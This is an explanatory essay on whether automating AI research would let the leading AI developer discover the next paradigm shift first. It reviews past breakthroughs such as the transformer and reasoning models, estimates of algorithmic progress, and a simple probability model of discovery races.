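# Whether automated AI research lets the leading developer discover paradigm shifts first

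## What is a paradigm shift in AI, and why might it change who leads?

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Their best models all use the transformer, a neural network design from 2017, and each company has spent years learning how to get more out of it. Suppose a company in third or fourth place finds a different design that learns far more from the same computing power. Much of what the leader knows about transformers would lose its value, and the company with the new design could pull ahead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay on the automation of AI research, mentions that the field might need a replacement for the transformer if progress with present methods stalls, though Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely.

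New ideas of this kind are known for reducing a leader's advantage, since anyone can have a good idea, but they gained that reputation when people did all of the research. AI systems now write most of the code inside the companies that build them. If they also come to find new basic methods, the developer whose systems do research best may find the next one first, and that is likely to be the developer already in the lead.

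### Shifts and refinements

A paradigm shift is a new basic method for building AI, such as the transformer, that allows progress the old method did not. A refinement improves the current method. For example, rewriting the training code to run faster produces the same model sooner and for less money.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measure the difference by how much computing power a new method saves. If the old method needs an amount C to reach a given performance and the new one needs only C/f, then f is the new method's compute-equivalent gain. For most of the changes to language models that they tested, such as a different way of normalising the signals inside the network, f stayed below 2 and seemed not to depend on C. For the change from an older design, the long short-term memory network, to the transformer, f was about 8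 at an easy performance target and 29 at a harder one, and it reaches roughly 350 when they extend the trend to the training budgets of 2023. The last figure should be treated with caution because the models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, far smaller than anything a leading developer would train. Still, a gain that grows with computing power is a reasonable way to represent a new path of progress in numbers.

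Some advances are hard to classify. In 2022 researchers found that developers should increase training data in proportion to model size, where earlier advice had favoured size. This correction, known as Chinchilla scaling, saves more compute at large scales than at moderate ones, so it resembles a small paradigm shift by Gundlach and colleagues' measure, even though it only changed the balance between data and model size. Anthropic lists the mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of a network works on each piece of text, beside the transformer as one of the field's few "eureka" moments. Yet Gundlach and colleagues estimate that its efficiency gain is a roughly constant factor of two, rather than one that grows with scale.

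Reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, are even harder to classify. Their developers use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach them to reason at length before answering. Much of the benefit comes from using more computing power when the model runs, and a measure of training efficiency largely misses that benefit. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, still count reasoning models as a new paradigm. This seems right, because longer reasoning gave developers a second quantity to scale up.

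Developers also tend to recognize a paradigm shift late. A method whose advantage grows with scale may look modest in a small trial, and Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some methods do worse than existing ones at small scale but better at large scale. A developer would then have to use a lot of experiment compute, the computing power for testing ideas, before it knew how good the method was. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. One, a doctoral student, doubted that anyone can recognize a paradigm-shifting idea in advance. If so, a small company could have the idea behind the next paradigm without knowing it, and a company with computing power to spare would be better placed to discover its value.

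### What AI researchers do, and what AI can do for them

AI research is mostly a loop in which a researcher chooses a question, proposes an idea, designs and runs an experiment, and then judges what the result means and whether to go on. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes similar steps and a possible use for AI in each: ranking ideas, writing and debugging code, watching long training runs for signs of failure, and finding patterns in the results.

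AI has advanced much further on some of these steps than on others. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) splits the work into more than sixty tasks under six headings: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. It rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does it with little or no human involvement. OpenAI has since sorted its coding agents' output under the same headings in *Research acceleration* (2026). Every kind of use grew between January and August 2026, notably technical help and the monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. Because that fraction is measured in text, it may understate AI's role in decisions about direction, which can take very little text. But OpenAI also says that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Anthropic similarly reports that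 its Claude models can match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment but fall well short of them in choosing goals.

Fifteen of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed also distinguished having ideas from executing them, and they often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two said more specifically that AI can produce thousands of ideas but has difficulty telling the good ones from the bad.

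Automation of this uneven kind can speed up the search for new paradigms as well as refinements to the current one. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, describes an imaginary laboratory with 1,000 research staff, of whom 800 look for gains within the current paradigm and 200 look for new ones. Both groups spend much of their time writing code and running experiments. AI that could only do these two tasks would therefore speed up both groups, and the 200 could test far more of their own ideas even if no AI system ever had a good one. How much sooner a breakthrough would come depends on how many promising directions remain, and on whether they need new data from the physical world, e.g., for robots, which automated researchers cannot collect by writing code.

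### Months ahead or better by how much?

A developer's lead can be measured in time, as how long a rival needs to reach the leader's present capability, or in capability, as how much better the leader's systems are at a given moment. When progress changes speed, one measure can grow or shrink while the other stays the same.

One common measure of AI capability is the length of the tasks a system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic reports that this length now doubles about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. If task length doubles every d months, a developer with a lead of L months has systems that can complete tasks 2^(L/d) times as long as its rival's can. A four-month lead therefore now means tasks about twice as long, up from about 1.5 times when doubling took seven months. Four months is also Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate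 of the lag between open models and the best closed ones, which Chan, Winter and colleagues cite.

| Task length doubles every | When the leader reaches 16-hour tasks, the rival manages | Lead in capability |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | about 11 hours | 1.5 times |
| 4 months | 8 hours | 2 times |
| 1 month (hypothetical) | 1 hour | 16 times |

The rival is equally late in every row. A company that copies a new method after four months may be slightly or far behind, depending on how fast the discoverer improves its systems in the meantime. A leader whose systems handle tasks twice as long as its rival's is seven months ahead in the first row but only one month ahead in the last, so a large lead in capability doesn't necessarily take long to close.

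### Chance or effort

There are two broad views of where paradigm shifts come from. One is the chance hypothesis, which holds that developers discover them more or less at random. If five serious developers had equal odds, there would be an 80% chance that someone other than the leader found the next shift first, and each shift would give the others a new chance to take the lead.

The effort hypothesis is that paradigm shifts result from research effort, meaning the combined quantity and quality of human and AI research work, together with experiment compute. If so, whoever has most of that effort will make most of the discoveries. Luck also matters in this view, since nobody can plan when a discovery will happen. The two views disagree about whether one developer can secure most of the chances of making one.

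Anthropic comes close to the effort hypothesis when it describes large-scale research progress as mostly a function of tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a developer can run and how quickly. But it argues this on the grounds that AI seldom advances by great insights, since paradigm-shifting ideas arrive years apart and most progress in between is incremental. This is good support for the effort hypothesis as applied to refinements, but it leaves largely open whether the hypothesis holds for the rare shifts that might change who leads. Among the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, six raised the concern that whoever first automates AI research could outpace everyone else, and one of them, who had worked at a leading company, expected the winner to take all. Three others doubted that any company could keep such an advantage to itself, given staff moves, espionage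 and the tendency for good ideas to emerge in several places at once.

For the effort hypothesis to favour the leader, four things have to be true.

1. Automated research can find new paradigms, or at least help people to find them much faster.
2. Extra effort buys discoveries. The discovery rate is the chance per unit of time that a given developer finds the next paradigm shift. If ten times the effort raised it by only a tenth, even a very large advantage in automation would come to little.
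3. The leader actually looks. A company that lives off the current method may prefer to spend its researchers, human or automated, on refining it.
4. Rivals do not soon have the same idea, whether they find it themselves or get it through publication, hiring, imitation or theft.

The argument as a whole is less likely to hold than any one of its steps. If each step had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the rest, all four would hold about 41 per cent of the time. They are probably not independent, since an AI system good enough to find new paradigms would presumably also make extra effort more productive. The consequences also depend on which step fails. If the first fails, insights still come from people, and the chance hypothesis regains much of its plausibility. If only the fourth fails, the leader still makes the discovery but gains little from making it first.

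### How far experts expect automation to go

Informed people differ most visibly on the first step. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a day-and-a-half closed-door workshop for researchers, forecasters and policy experts from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants with strong views fell into two clusters. One expected rapid progress towards very high degrees of automation, while the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Participants reached no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or to plateau.

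Toner and colleagues trace much of this to four different pictures of how automation proceeds. In the "explosion", AI does a growing share of the research, and a productivity gain of perhaps 20 per cent becomes tenfold, then a hundredfold, then a thousandfold. In the "fizzle", AI also does a growing share, but the results are too small to sustain further gains. The third picture is named after Amdahl's law, a rule in computing that the parts of a process that do not speed up limit how fast the whole can go. If choosing research directions takes a tenth of the total time and AI speeds up only the rest, research can never become more than ten times faster. In the "expanding pie", people keep discovering that progress requires a new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make.

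The explosion scenario fits the effort hypothesis best. Toner and colleagues expect that, if AI research becomes highly automated, the companies with the most computing power will have an advantage because they can run more automated researchers or run them faster. In the Amdahl scenario, a leader with superb automation may still have to wait for somebody to have an idea. The fizzle is the least favorable scenario for a leader, because progress from the current method would run out early and everyone would need a new one.

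This question is hard to settle with evidence because each side can explain the other's best examples in its own terms. When a model is clumsy with a mouse and keyboard, one side sees a sign of limited intelligence and the other blames poor software tools. The first side is impressed by the rapid automation of coding, while the second replies that coding is unusually easy to specify and check.

Researchers' views also seem to depend on where they work. In Field and colleagues' interviews, researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a path to automated AI research through incremental improvement, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. The sample was small and not random (25 interviews from 182 invitations), but the disagreement matters for who will lead. If the academics are right, people must find at least one more paradigm before AI can take over the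 search, and it could still come from anywhere.

Both the workshop and the interviews took place in 2025, before AI systems wrote most of the leading companies' code. By September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic, judged that AI was on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They also concede that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate. Toner and colleagues sort research tasks into four levels, from lowest to highest: engineering, conducting experiments, proposing experiments, and setting the direction of research. In January 2026, they knew of no benchmark for the top two levels and warned that signs of progress there might appear only shortly before full automation.

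## Did past breakthroughs in AI really come from anywhere?

Much of the chance hypothesis's appeal comes from history. In 2012, three people at a university transformed image recognition using two video-game graphics cards, and people who doubt that a leader can secure the next breakthrough are likely to cite this case. One case is weak evidence of how often this happens, so the table below lists six of the best-known paradigm shifts by date. The last column is a matter of judgement, because several companies profited from each shift.

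| Shift | Origin | Was the finder already a leader? | Computing power for early demonstrations | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep convolutional networks | University of Toronto, 2012 | Not in image recognition | 2 graphics cards for 5 to 6 days | Google, which soon hired all three authors |
| Attention | University of Montreal, 2014 | Not in translation | About 5 days of training per model | Google |
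| Transformer | Google, 2017 | Yes | 8 graphics processors for 3.5 days | OpenAI, along with Google |
| Learning from human feedback | OpenAI and DeepMind, 2017 | DeepMind yes, OpenAI not yet | Small: video games and simulated robots | OpenAI |
| Large-scale language pretraining | Several groups, above all OpenAI and Google, 2018–2019 | Google yes, OpenAI not yet | From 3 graphics cards for 2 weeks to 32 specialised chips for 1 week | OpenAI |
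| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | OpenAI, 2024 | Yes | Undisclosed | OpenAI, then its rivals |

### Who found them, and with what

The Toronto network had 60 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that a version of it won the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its five best guesses missed the right label for 15.3% of the images, against 26.2% for the runner-up. But the team was hardly new to the field, since Geoffrey Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades. Convolutional networks were also an old idea, which earlier computers had been too slow to exploit at this size. The team added scale, fast code for graphics processors (GPUs) and several training tricks, and expected further gains "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets".

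Two years later Dzmitry Bahdanau, of Jacobs University Bremen, worked on translation with Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio in Montreal. Neural translators of the time encoded a whole sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers, and did badly on long sentences. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014) described a network that looked back at the relevant source words as it produced each new word, a mechanism now called attention. Canadian public agencies supported the work. Other groups were close to the idea, since Alex Graves had used a similar mechanism for handwriting the year before.

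These two cases are the best support for the view that breakthroughs can come from outside the leading companies. But Hinton's and Bengio's groups were among the few that had specialised in neural networks while most of the field preferred other methods. Anyone guessing in 2011 where the next advance in neural networks would come from would probably have named both.

The transformer came from Google, which already led the field. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced a translation model built from attention alone, without the older recurrent design, which processes a text one word after another. Its largest model translated English to German better than a combination of several earlier Google models that had taken about eight times as much computation to train. Many university laboratories could have afforded the eight GPUs it needed, so Google's advantage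 may have lain more in people and software. One of the paper's eight authors tested "countless model variants", and two others spent long days rebuilding the shared code, which greatly sped up the rest of the work.

In the same month, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) how to train a system on people's choices between examples of its behaviour. A run with 5,000 choices took about five hours of human work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage. The researchers too built on academic work, including a 2012 framework for learning from preferences. OpenAI later used the method to turn its language models into ChatGPT.

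Language pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of general text before taking on particular tasks, came from several organisations. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) lists the hardware used to train three early models. ELMo, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, trained on three consumer graphics cards for two weeks. The smaller version of Google's BERT trained on 16 of Google's own AI chips for four days, and OpenAI's GPT-2 trained on 32 newer Google chips for a week. OpenAI was then much smaller than Google, and overtook it largely by scaling up pretraining further than anyone else. This is the clearest case in the table of a challenger within the industry using a shift to take the lead.

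OpenAI was itself the leader by the time of its o1 reasoning model. Ilya Sutskever, one of the Toronto three and later OpenAI's chief scientist, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025 that discovering o1's reasoning arguably didn't take an especially large amount of compute. He added that no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64 GPUs, equivalent to perhaps two of today's. Sutskever has an interest in this view, because his start-up has raised far less money than its largest competitors. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that the transformer only became the standard design because it kept working as compute increased, and Sutskever agreed.

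The reasoning shift also needed a good model to start from. Reinforcement learning strengthens successful attempts, so it can do little with a model that almost never succeeds. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* mentions several findings that this kind of training works much less well on small models. *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* attributes part of reinforcement learning's success to language models that had become good enough to earn some reward from the start. Few organisations had such a model while OpenAI was developing o1. Hundreds of people may have had the idea of training a language model to reason, but probably only a handful of companies could have found out that it worked.

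### From universities to companies

After 2014, every shift in the table came wholly or mainly from companies or from OpenAI, which began as a well-funded non-profit laboratory. Smaller innovations also shifted toward industry. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 innovations behind the pretraining of two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that 29 came from industry and seven from universities. Universities produced three of the four earliest, published between 2014 and 2017, but only four of the 32 that followed. The list probably overstates the role of companies somewhat, since developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek, for example, had developed five of the 17 innovations behind its model.

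The production of finished models is even more concentrated. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counts 87 notable models from industry in 2025 and one from academia. But universities wrote more of the 100 most-cited AI papers than anyone else in both 2022 and 2024, while the number written by companies without academic partners fell from 19 to six. Universities may still produce many of the field's ideas, but companies may also be publishing less of what they discover. Stanford HAI also finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stopped disclosing basic facts about their largest models, such as the number of parameters.

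Rising costs probably explain only part of the move to companies. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computing, Barnett found that the amount grew about 2.5 times a year, while the computing power that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3 times. All the experiments in the transformer paper together took about 4 × 10^19 arithmetic operations, and a 2024 Meta paper on predicting several words at once took nearly 10,000 times as many. Yet a limit of eight modern GPUs would have allowed about half of the 36 innovations. The innovations took more computing than Barnett's figures show, because the figures leave out failed experiments and most later tests at large scale, but a well-equipped university could still have developed many of them. Companies also had higher salaries, more engineers and large models for testing ideas.

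All of this happened before AI systems did much research. If research automation favours a few companies, it will add to an existing concentration. Lone outsiders had become rare by 2018, so a realistic version of the chance hypothesis has to be about luck among perhaps five or ten developers.

### How much progress came from paradigm shifts?

Where paradigm shifts come from matters less for the race if most progress comes from refinements. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that better methods had made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. On average, the compute needed for a given performance halved every eight months. The smoothness of this trend suggests that it came from many small improvements.

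Gundlach and colleagues tried to find the individual improvements behind it. They removed innovations from a small transformer, separately and together, to measure the compute-equivalent gain of each. They also trained transformers and older long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) at a range of sizes, fitted a curve to each design's results, and extended the curves to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical large training budget in 2023.

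Small improvements turned out to overlap. Multiplying the separate gains, including the change from LSTM to transformer, predicted a total of 21.7 at small scale, but a model with all of them was only 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM. At the 2023 budget the estimated total was far larger:

352 (LSTM to transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla scaling) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

Because these gains multiply, we compare their shares in logarithms. The transformer accounts for ln 352 / ln 3,360, or about 72%, of the total gain, and the transformer and Chinchilla scaling together account for 88%. By this account, language models improved mainly through one paradigm shift and one correction to how developers used it. The smooth trend then came largely from companies running the same new method on more and more compute.

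The exact shares depend on extending curves from tiny models to enormous ones, although the two changes still made up a majority when Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the curves by 25% either way. Their total also differs from the earlier 22,000 by a factor of 6.5. One critic, in *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, such as new ways of storing a model's working memory and of stabilising training. Some of these may matter more at large scale. Forethought points to two studies in which the gain from the mixture-of-experts design grows with compute and reaches 7 or even 20 times, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant gain of 2 times.

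*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that past gains depended on scale, and formalises an extreme version of this dependence. The usual model is C = A · T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the training compute, so better algorithms help at any budget. In the extreme version, C = min(A, T) · T, so better algorithms add nothing once A exceeds T. But the paper suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because their budgets were growing and they were looking for such methods. With fixed budgets, they might have made different discoveries, so past gains may not show what is possible without more compute.

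In September 2026, Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, written for Dwarkesh Podcast. They took a published model recipe and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained combinations of the two with up to 10^19 operations. Prediction error isn't a fair way to compare models trained on different texts, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. At the largest budget, progress in data had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and progress in model recipes the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. The changes in data were clearly refinements. The 2019 text was a small collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the 2025 text drew on a far larger part of the web, and its makers had trained a classifier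 to pick out the most useful pages.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they cover different periods. The oldest recipe that Patel and Han tested was GPT-2, which is already a transformer, so their study begins after the largest gain in the other study. Both find modest gains from model design in the years after the transformer was introduced.

The estimates differ on data. Gundlach and colleagues judged from earlier publications that better data was worth at most a factor of 3, and left it out of their total because the estimate was too uncertain. Multiplying their total of 3,360 by Patel and Han's estimate of 12 for data would reduce the transformer's share from 72% to about 55%. This probably overstates data's contribution, because the product of about 40,000 exceeds even the original estimate of 22,000. It also assumes that a gain measured at 10^19 operations holds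 at compute budgets over a thousand times larger, and Patel and Han suspect that large models benefit less from careful filtering.

Patel and Han also warn against concluding that research on model design was unimportant. Much of it went into keeping very large training runs stable and within the hardware's memory, and a comparison at a small, fixed budget misses most of that benefit. Neither study measures reasoning models. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the shift to reasoning helped about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, though these models cost considerably more to run.

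So a large part of past progress did depend on rare shifts, as the chance hypothesis requires for a lucky rival to overturn the leader. But the transformer's advantage grew with the compute behind it, so most of its value went to whoever could afford to scale it up. The researchers may not have known how useful their discoveries would become. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, notes that researchers invented the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems. A small laboratory that had found the transformer in 2017 would have had a better translation system, but would have needed a great deal of money to turn it into anything like GPT-3.

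### Luck within a small group

The leader at the time clearly found two of the six shifts, the transformer and reasoning. If five equally matched developers had found the shifts at random, the leader would have found two or more about 34% of the time, and with ten developers about 11% of the time. The record is compatible with both a good deal of luck among serious competitors and a substantial advantage for the leader, and six cases are too few to tell the two apart.

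The timing of a paradigm shift may be easier to predict than who discovers it. Forethought argues that methods whose benefit grows with scale become easier to notice as compute budgets grow, and that even a badly built transformer would obviously outperform an LSTM today. If this is right, growing budgets keep making new methods discoverable, and the developers with the most compute can try them first.

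The list was also chosen in hindsight, so it includes only ideas that succeeded and omits the failed ones that leaders and outsiders pursued in the same years. Choosing different successes would also change the pattern. Diffusion models, the basis of many image generators, came from researchers at Stanford and Berkeley between 2015 and 2020, so including them would make universities look stronger.

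The answer depends even more on what counts as the discovery. Convolutional networks, learning from human preferences and something close to attention all existed before the papers that now get the credit. The table dates each breakthrough by its first convincing demonstration, which favours whoever had the data, engineers and computing power to make the idea work. A list based on when each idea first appeared would include more academics and more unexpected sources. The first demonstration is probably the better measure for predicting who will lead, since an idea that nobody has shown to work does not change anyone's position.

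## Why would automation favour the leader?

People made the six paradigm shifts between 2012 and 2024, and a company that wanted more research effort had to hire more researchers. With automated researchers, a developer can run as many copies as its computing power allows. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI systems became as good as experts at AI research, and cost about as much to run as today's systems, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. The leading companies now employ thousands. Research effort would then depend mainly on how good a developer's models are and how many copies it can run. The leader has the best models by definition, and often has a great deal of compute too.

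### From a research tool to a lasting lead

Economists outlined this argument before large language models existed. In 1957 Zvi Griliches called a technique for breeding hybrid corn "the invention of a method of inventing", because breeders could use it to develop varieties for many different places. Cockburn, Henderson and Stern (2018), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Innovation*, suggested that deep learning might be an invention of the same kind with far wider uses. Much research is a search in which each new attempt takes skilled labour. A learning system costs a lot to build but little per attempt, so laboratories would replace some of that labour with capital. A company that moved early could collect more data than its rivals and become hard to challenge, leaving newcomers less able to drive technological change.

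Cockburn and colleagues did not think automation would inevitably favour the leader. Barriers to entry could also fall, because a newcomer may be able to rent research capital instead of recruiting specialists one at a time. They estimated that more than 20 firms were doing significant research on self-driving vehicles in 2018, and none had a decisive advantage. Their argument was mostly about data for particular applications, such as drug discovery. The feedback is more direct in automated AI research, because the research improves the tool that does it.

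*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three groups. One of them, the dominance doctrine, makes a much stronger claim, that whoever first builds sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. On this view, once AI systems do most or all of the work of improving AI, the abilities of human experts no longer limit progress, and AI may even relieve a shortage of compute by designing better chips. The pace then depends only on how good the best available systems are at AI research. The developer with the best systems improves fastest, so its lead can only grow, and even a small lead becomes insurmountable.

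Amadori and colleagues report this view without endorsing it, and cite several people who hold some version of it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has written that a temporary lead could become "a durable advantage". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if AI progress accelerates sharply. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who has criticised the rhetoric of an AI race, still finds it plausible that the leader could at some point make its advantage permanent. Anthropic made the strongest claim in a pitch deck that TechCrunch reported on, predicting that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

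It is too early to judge that prediction, but Anthropic no longer writes as if the lead were secure. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition between the United States and China, puts American models at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones and warns that China could still overtake them. It also describes how a lead might grow. More compute allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and frontier models increasingly do this research themselves, so that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". Anthropic thinks the right policies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The essay argues for tighter controls on chip exports, which would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, so the company stands to gain from its recommendation. Even if the American lead were secure, it would still be unclear which American company would find the next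 paradigm.

These arguments mostly treat AI progress as one quantity, without separating refinements from paradigm shifts. Hyperdimensional does separate them. Automated research could speed up progress within the familiar paradigm, which it argues may matter less than many in the industry believe, or it could fundamentally change AI and the strategic situation. Faster refinement alone would not protect the leader from a rival with a new method. Entrenchment, in which the leader keeps its lead from one paradigm to the next, requires that research effort also improve the leader's chance of finding the new method first.

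### A model of the race

Economists have a standard way to represent a race for a discovery, which Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, traces to work by Loury, Lee and Wilde, and Reinganum between 1979 and 1982. If E is a developer's research effort, its discovery rate is

discovery rate = k × E^b

where k reflects how hard the problem is and is the same for everyone. The exponent b measures the returns to research effort. If b is 0, effort makes no difference. If b is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate, and if b is 0.5, it takes four times the effort to double the rate.

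When developers search independently, the chance that one of them finds the shift first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. For the leader, this is

chance of being first = (leader's E)^b / (sum of E^b over all developers, leader included)

The factor k cancels out, so a harder problem takes longer to solve but doesn't change who is likely to solve it.

Suppose the leader has a research effort of 4 and every rival has an effort of 1. The percentages calculated from these hypothetical figures illustrate the reasoning and are not estimates of any real company's chances.

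| | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader finds the next shift, against 4 rivals | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Leader finds the next shift, against 20 rivals | 5% | 9% | 17% |
| Leader finds the next three shifts, against 4 rivals | 1% | 4% | 12.5% |
| The same, if each win doubles the leader's effort | 1% | 7% | 27% |

The b = 0 column shows the pure chance hypothesis, in which five developers have equal odds. With b = 1, the leader has half of all the effort and therefore a 50% chance of finding the next shift first. With twenty rivals instead of four, the leader is still four times as likely as any single rival to find it first, but there is an 83% chance that one of the rivals does. The claim that the leader is the most likely finder is therefore compatible with the claim that the breakthrough will probably come from somewhere else.

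The result is very sensitive to b, the exponent on research effort. To have a 50% chance of finding a paradigm shift first against four equal rivals, the leader needs 4^(1/b) times the effort of each. That is four times if b is 1 and 16 times if b is 0.5, but about a million times if b is 0.1. Estimates of returns to research effort in AI mostly concern steady improvement, and they may not hold for rare shifts.

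One argument that b is well above zero comes from the history of the transformer. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) summarises a conversation in which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas explained how someone could have invented it two years earlier. Many researchers already knew that attention made training easier to run in parallel and helped carry information across long texts. If the parts were available and nobody had put them together, a larger search might well have found the transformer sooner. However, the right combination is easier to see in hindsight, and a search in 2015 would also have tried many combinations that led nowhere.

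### When everyone automates

If automation multiplied every developer's effort by ten, paradigm shifts would come sooner, but none of the percentages in the table would change, because they depend only on the ratio of the leader's effort to its rivals'. Suppose that b is 1 and that a developer with an effort of 1 finds a shift once in 20 years on average. The leader and four rivals together then find one every two and a half years, and with ten times the effort they find one every three months. This makes the leader less secure over any fixed period. For example, the chance that a whole year passes without any rival finding a shift falls from 82% to 14%.

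Automation can entrench the leader only if it makes research effort more unequal. Faster growth could do this, because the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. Suppose four rivals are each four months behind the leader in research effort, and b is 1. If effort doubles every four months, the leader has twice as much as each rival and a 33% chance of finding the next shift. If it doubles every month, the leader has 16 times as much and an 80% chance.

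The same example weakens the claim that any gap can only grow. If each developer's progress depends only on its own systems, a rival that starts four months behind follows the same path four months later. The lead in time grows only if the leader has something its rivals don't get by waiting, such as a larger supply of chips or a discovery they fail to repeat.

It is also unclear how much of a leader's automated work should count as effort in this model. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) predicts that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to train models on large numbers of chips. This would make experiments far easier, but Lambert doesn't expect it to make the models dramatically different in nature. Good ideas would become more valuable relative to good execution. If every serious developer could get as much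 engineering as it needed, a leader with four times as many coding agents might have only a slight advantage in ideas and judgement. If its effective effort were 1.2 and each of four rivals had 1, its chance of finding the next shift would be 23%, compared with 20% if all five were equal.

### When each win helps with the next

A new paradigm may make AI better at AI research, which gives whoever finds it more research effort for finding the next one. In the last row of the table, the leader's effort starts at 4 and doubles with each win, while its four rivals stay at 1 each. With b = 1, the leader's chance of winning is 4/8 in the first race, 8/12 in the second and 16/20 in the third, so it wins all three about 27% of the time, compared with 12.5% without compounding.

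The difference grows over a longer series. Without compounding, the chance that the leader has won every race so far keeps falling towards zero. With compounding, it never falls below about 21%, because after a few wins the leader is almost certain to win the next race. A permanent lead is a real possibility, though in this example the leader still loses at least one of the first three races 73% of the time.

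Compounding can help rivals too. If a rival's effort also doubles each time it finds a shift first, a rival that finds the first two will have caught up with the leader. There is about an 11% chance that one of the four rivals does this. Compounding therefore strengthens any developer's advantage, even one that began with luck.

How plausible is it that a win would double a developer's research effort? According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, progress keeps accelerating by itself only if, with research labour held constant, a 1% increase in the stock of ideas raises the rate of new ideas by more than 1%. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the increase has been well below 1%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says decades of progress could happen in years if each advance that speeds up AI research also makes the next one easier. In a pilot study it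 cites, forecasters considered scenarios where AI does better than human researchers at month-long projects. They gave an 18% chance that some two-year period in the next few years would bring as much progress as 2018 to 2024 did.

However, the leader can become entrenched without this kind of acceleration. A win only has to raise the winner's effort more than it raises everyone else's. This could happen even while progress across the field is slowing, as long as the winner keeps most of the benefit of its discovery.

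### Discoveries that only the leader can make

So far every developer has had some chance of finding the next shift. But some shifts may be discoverable only with AI systems above a certain level of capability, and a developer without such a system would have no chance of finding them. Reasoning models were a mild example, because they needed a good language model to start from.

A leader that passes such a threshold first has the search to itself until its rivals follow. If its lead is L months and it would need w months on average to find the shift alone, the chance that it succeeds before anyone else can start is

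1 − e^(−L/w)

With a four-month lead and an average wait of two months, the leader has an 86% chance of making the discovery before its rivals pass the threshold. The chance falls to 39% if the average wait is eight months, and to 8% if it is four years. If the leader hasn't made the discovery by then, it enters the ordinary race, which it has a 50% chance of winning with b = 1 and four rivals. Its overall chances are therefore 93%, 70% and 54%. A threshold gives the leader a large advantage only if the discovery comes quickly once it is possible. Automation could make this more likely by shortening the wait.

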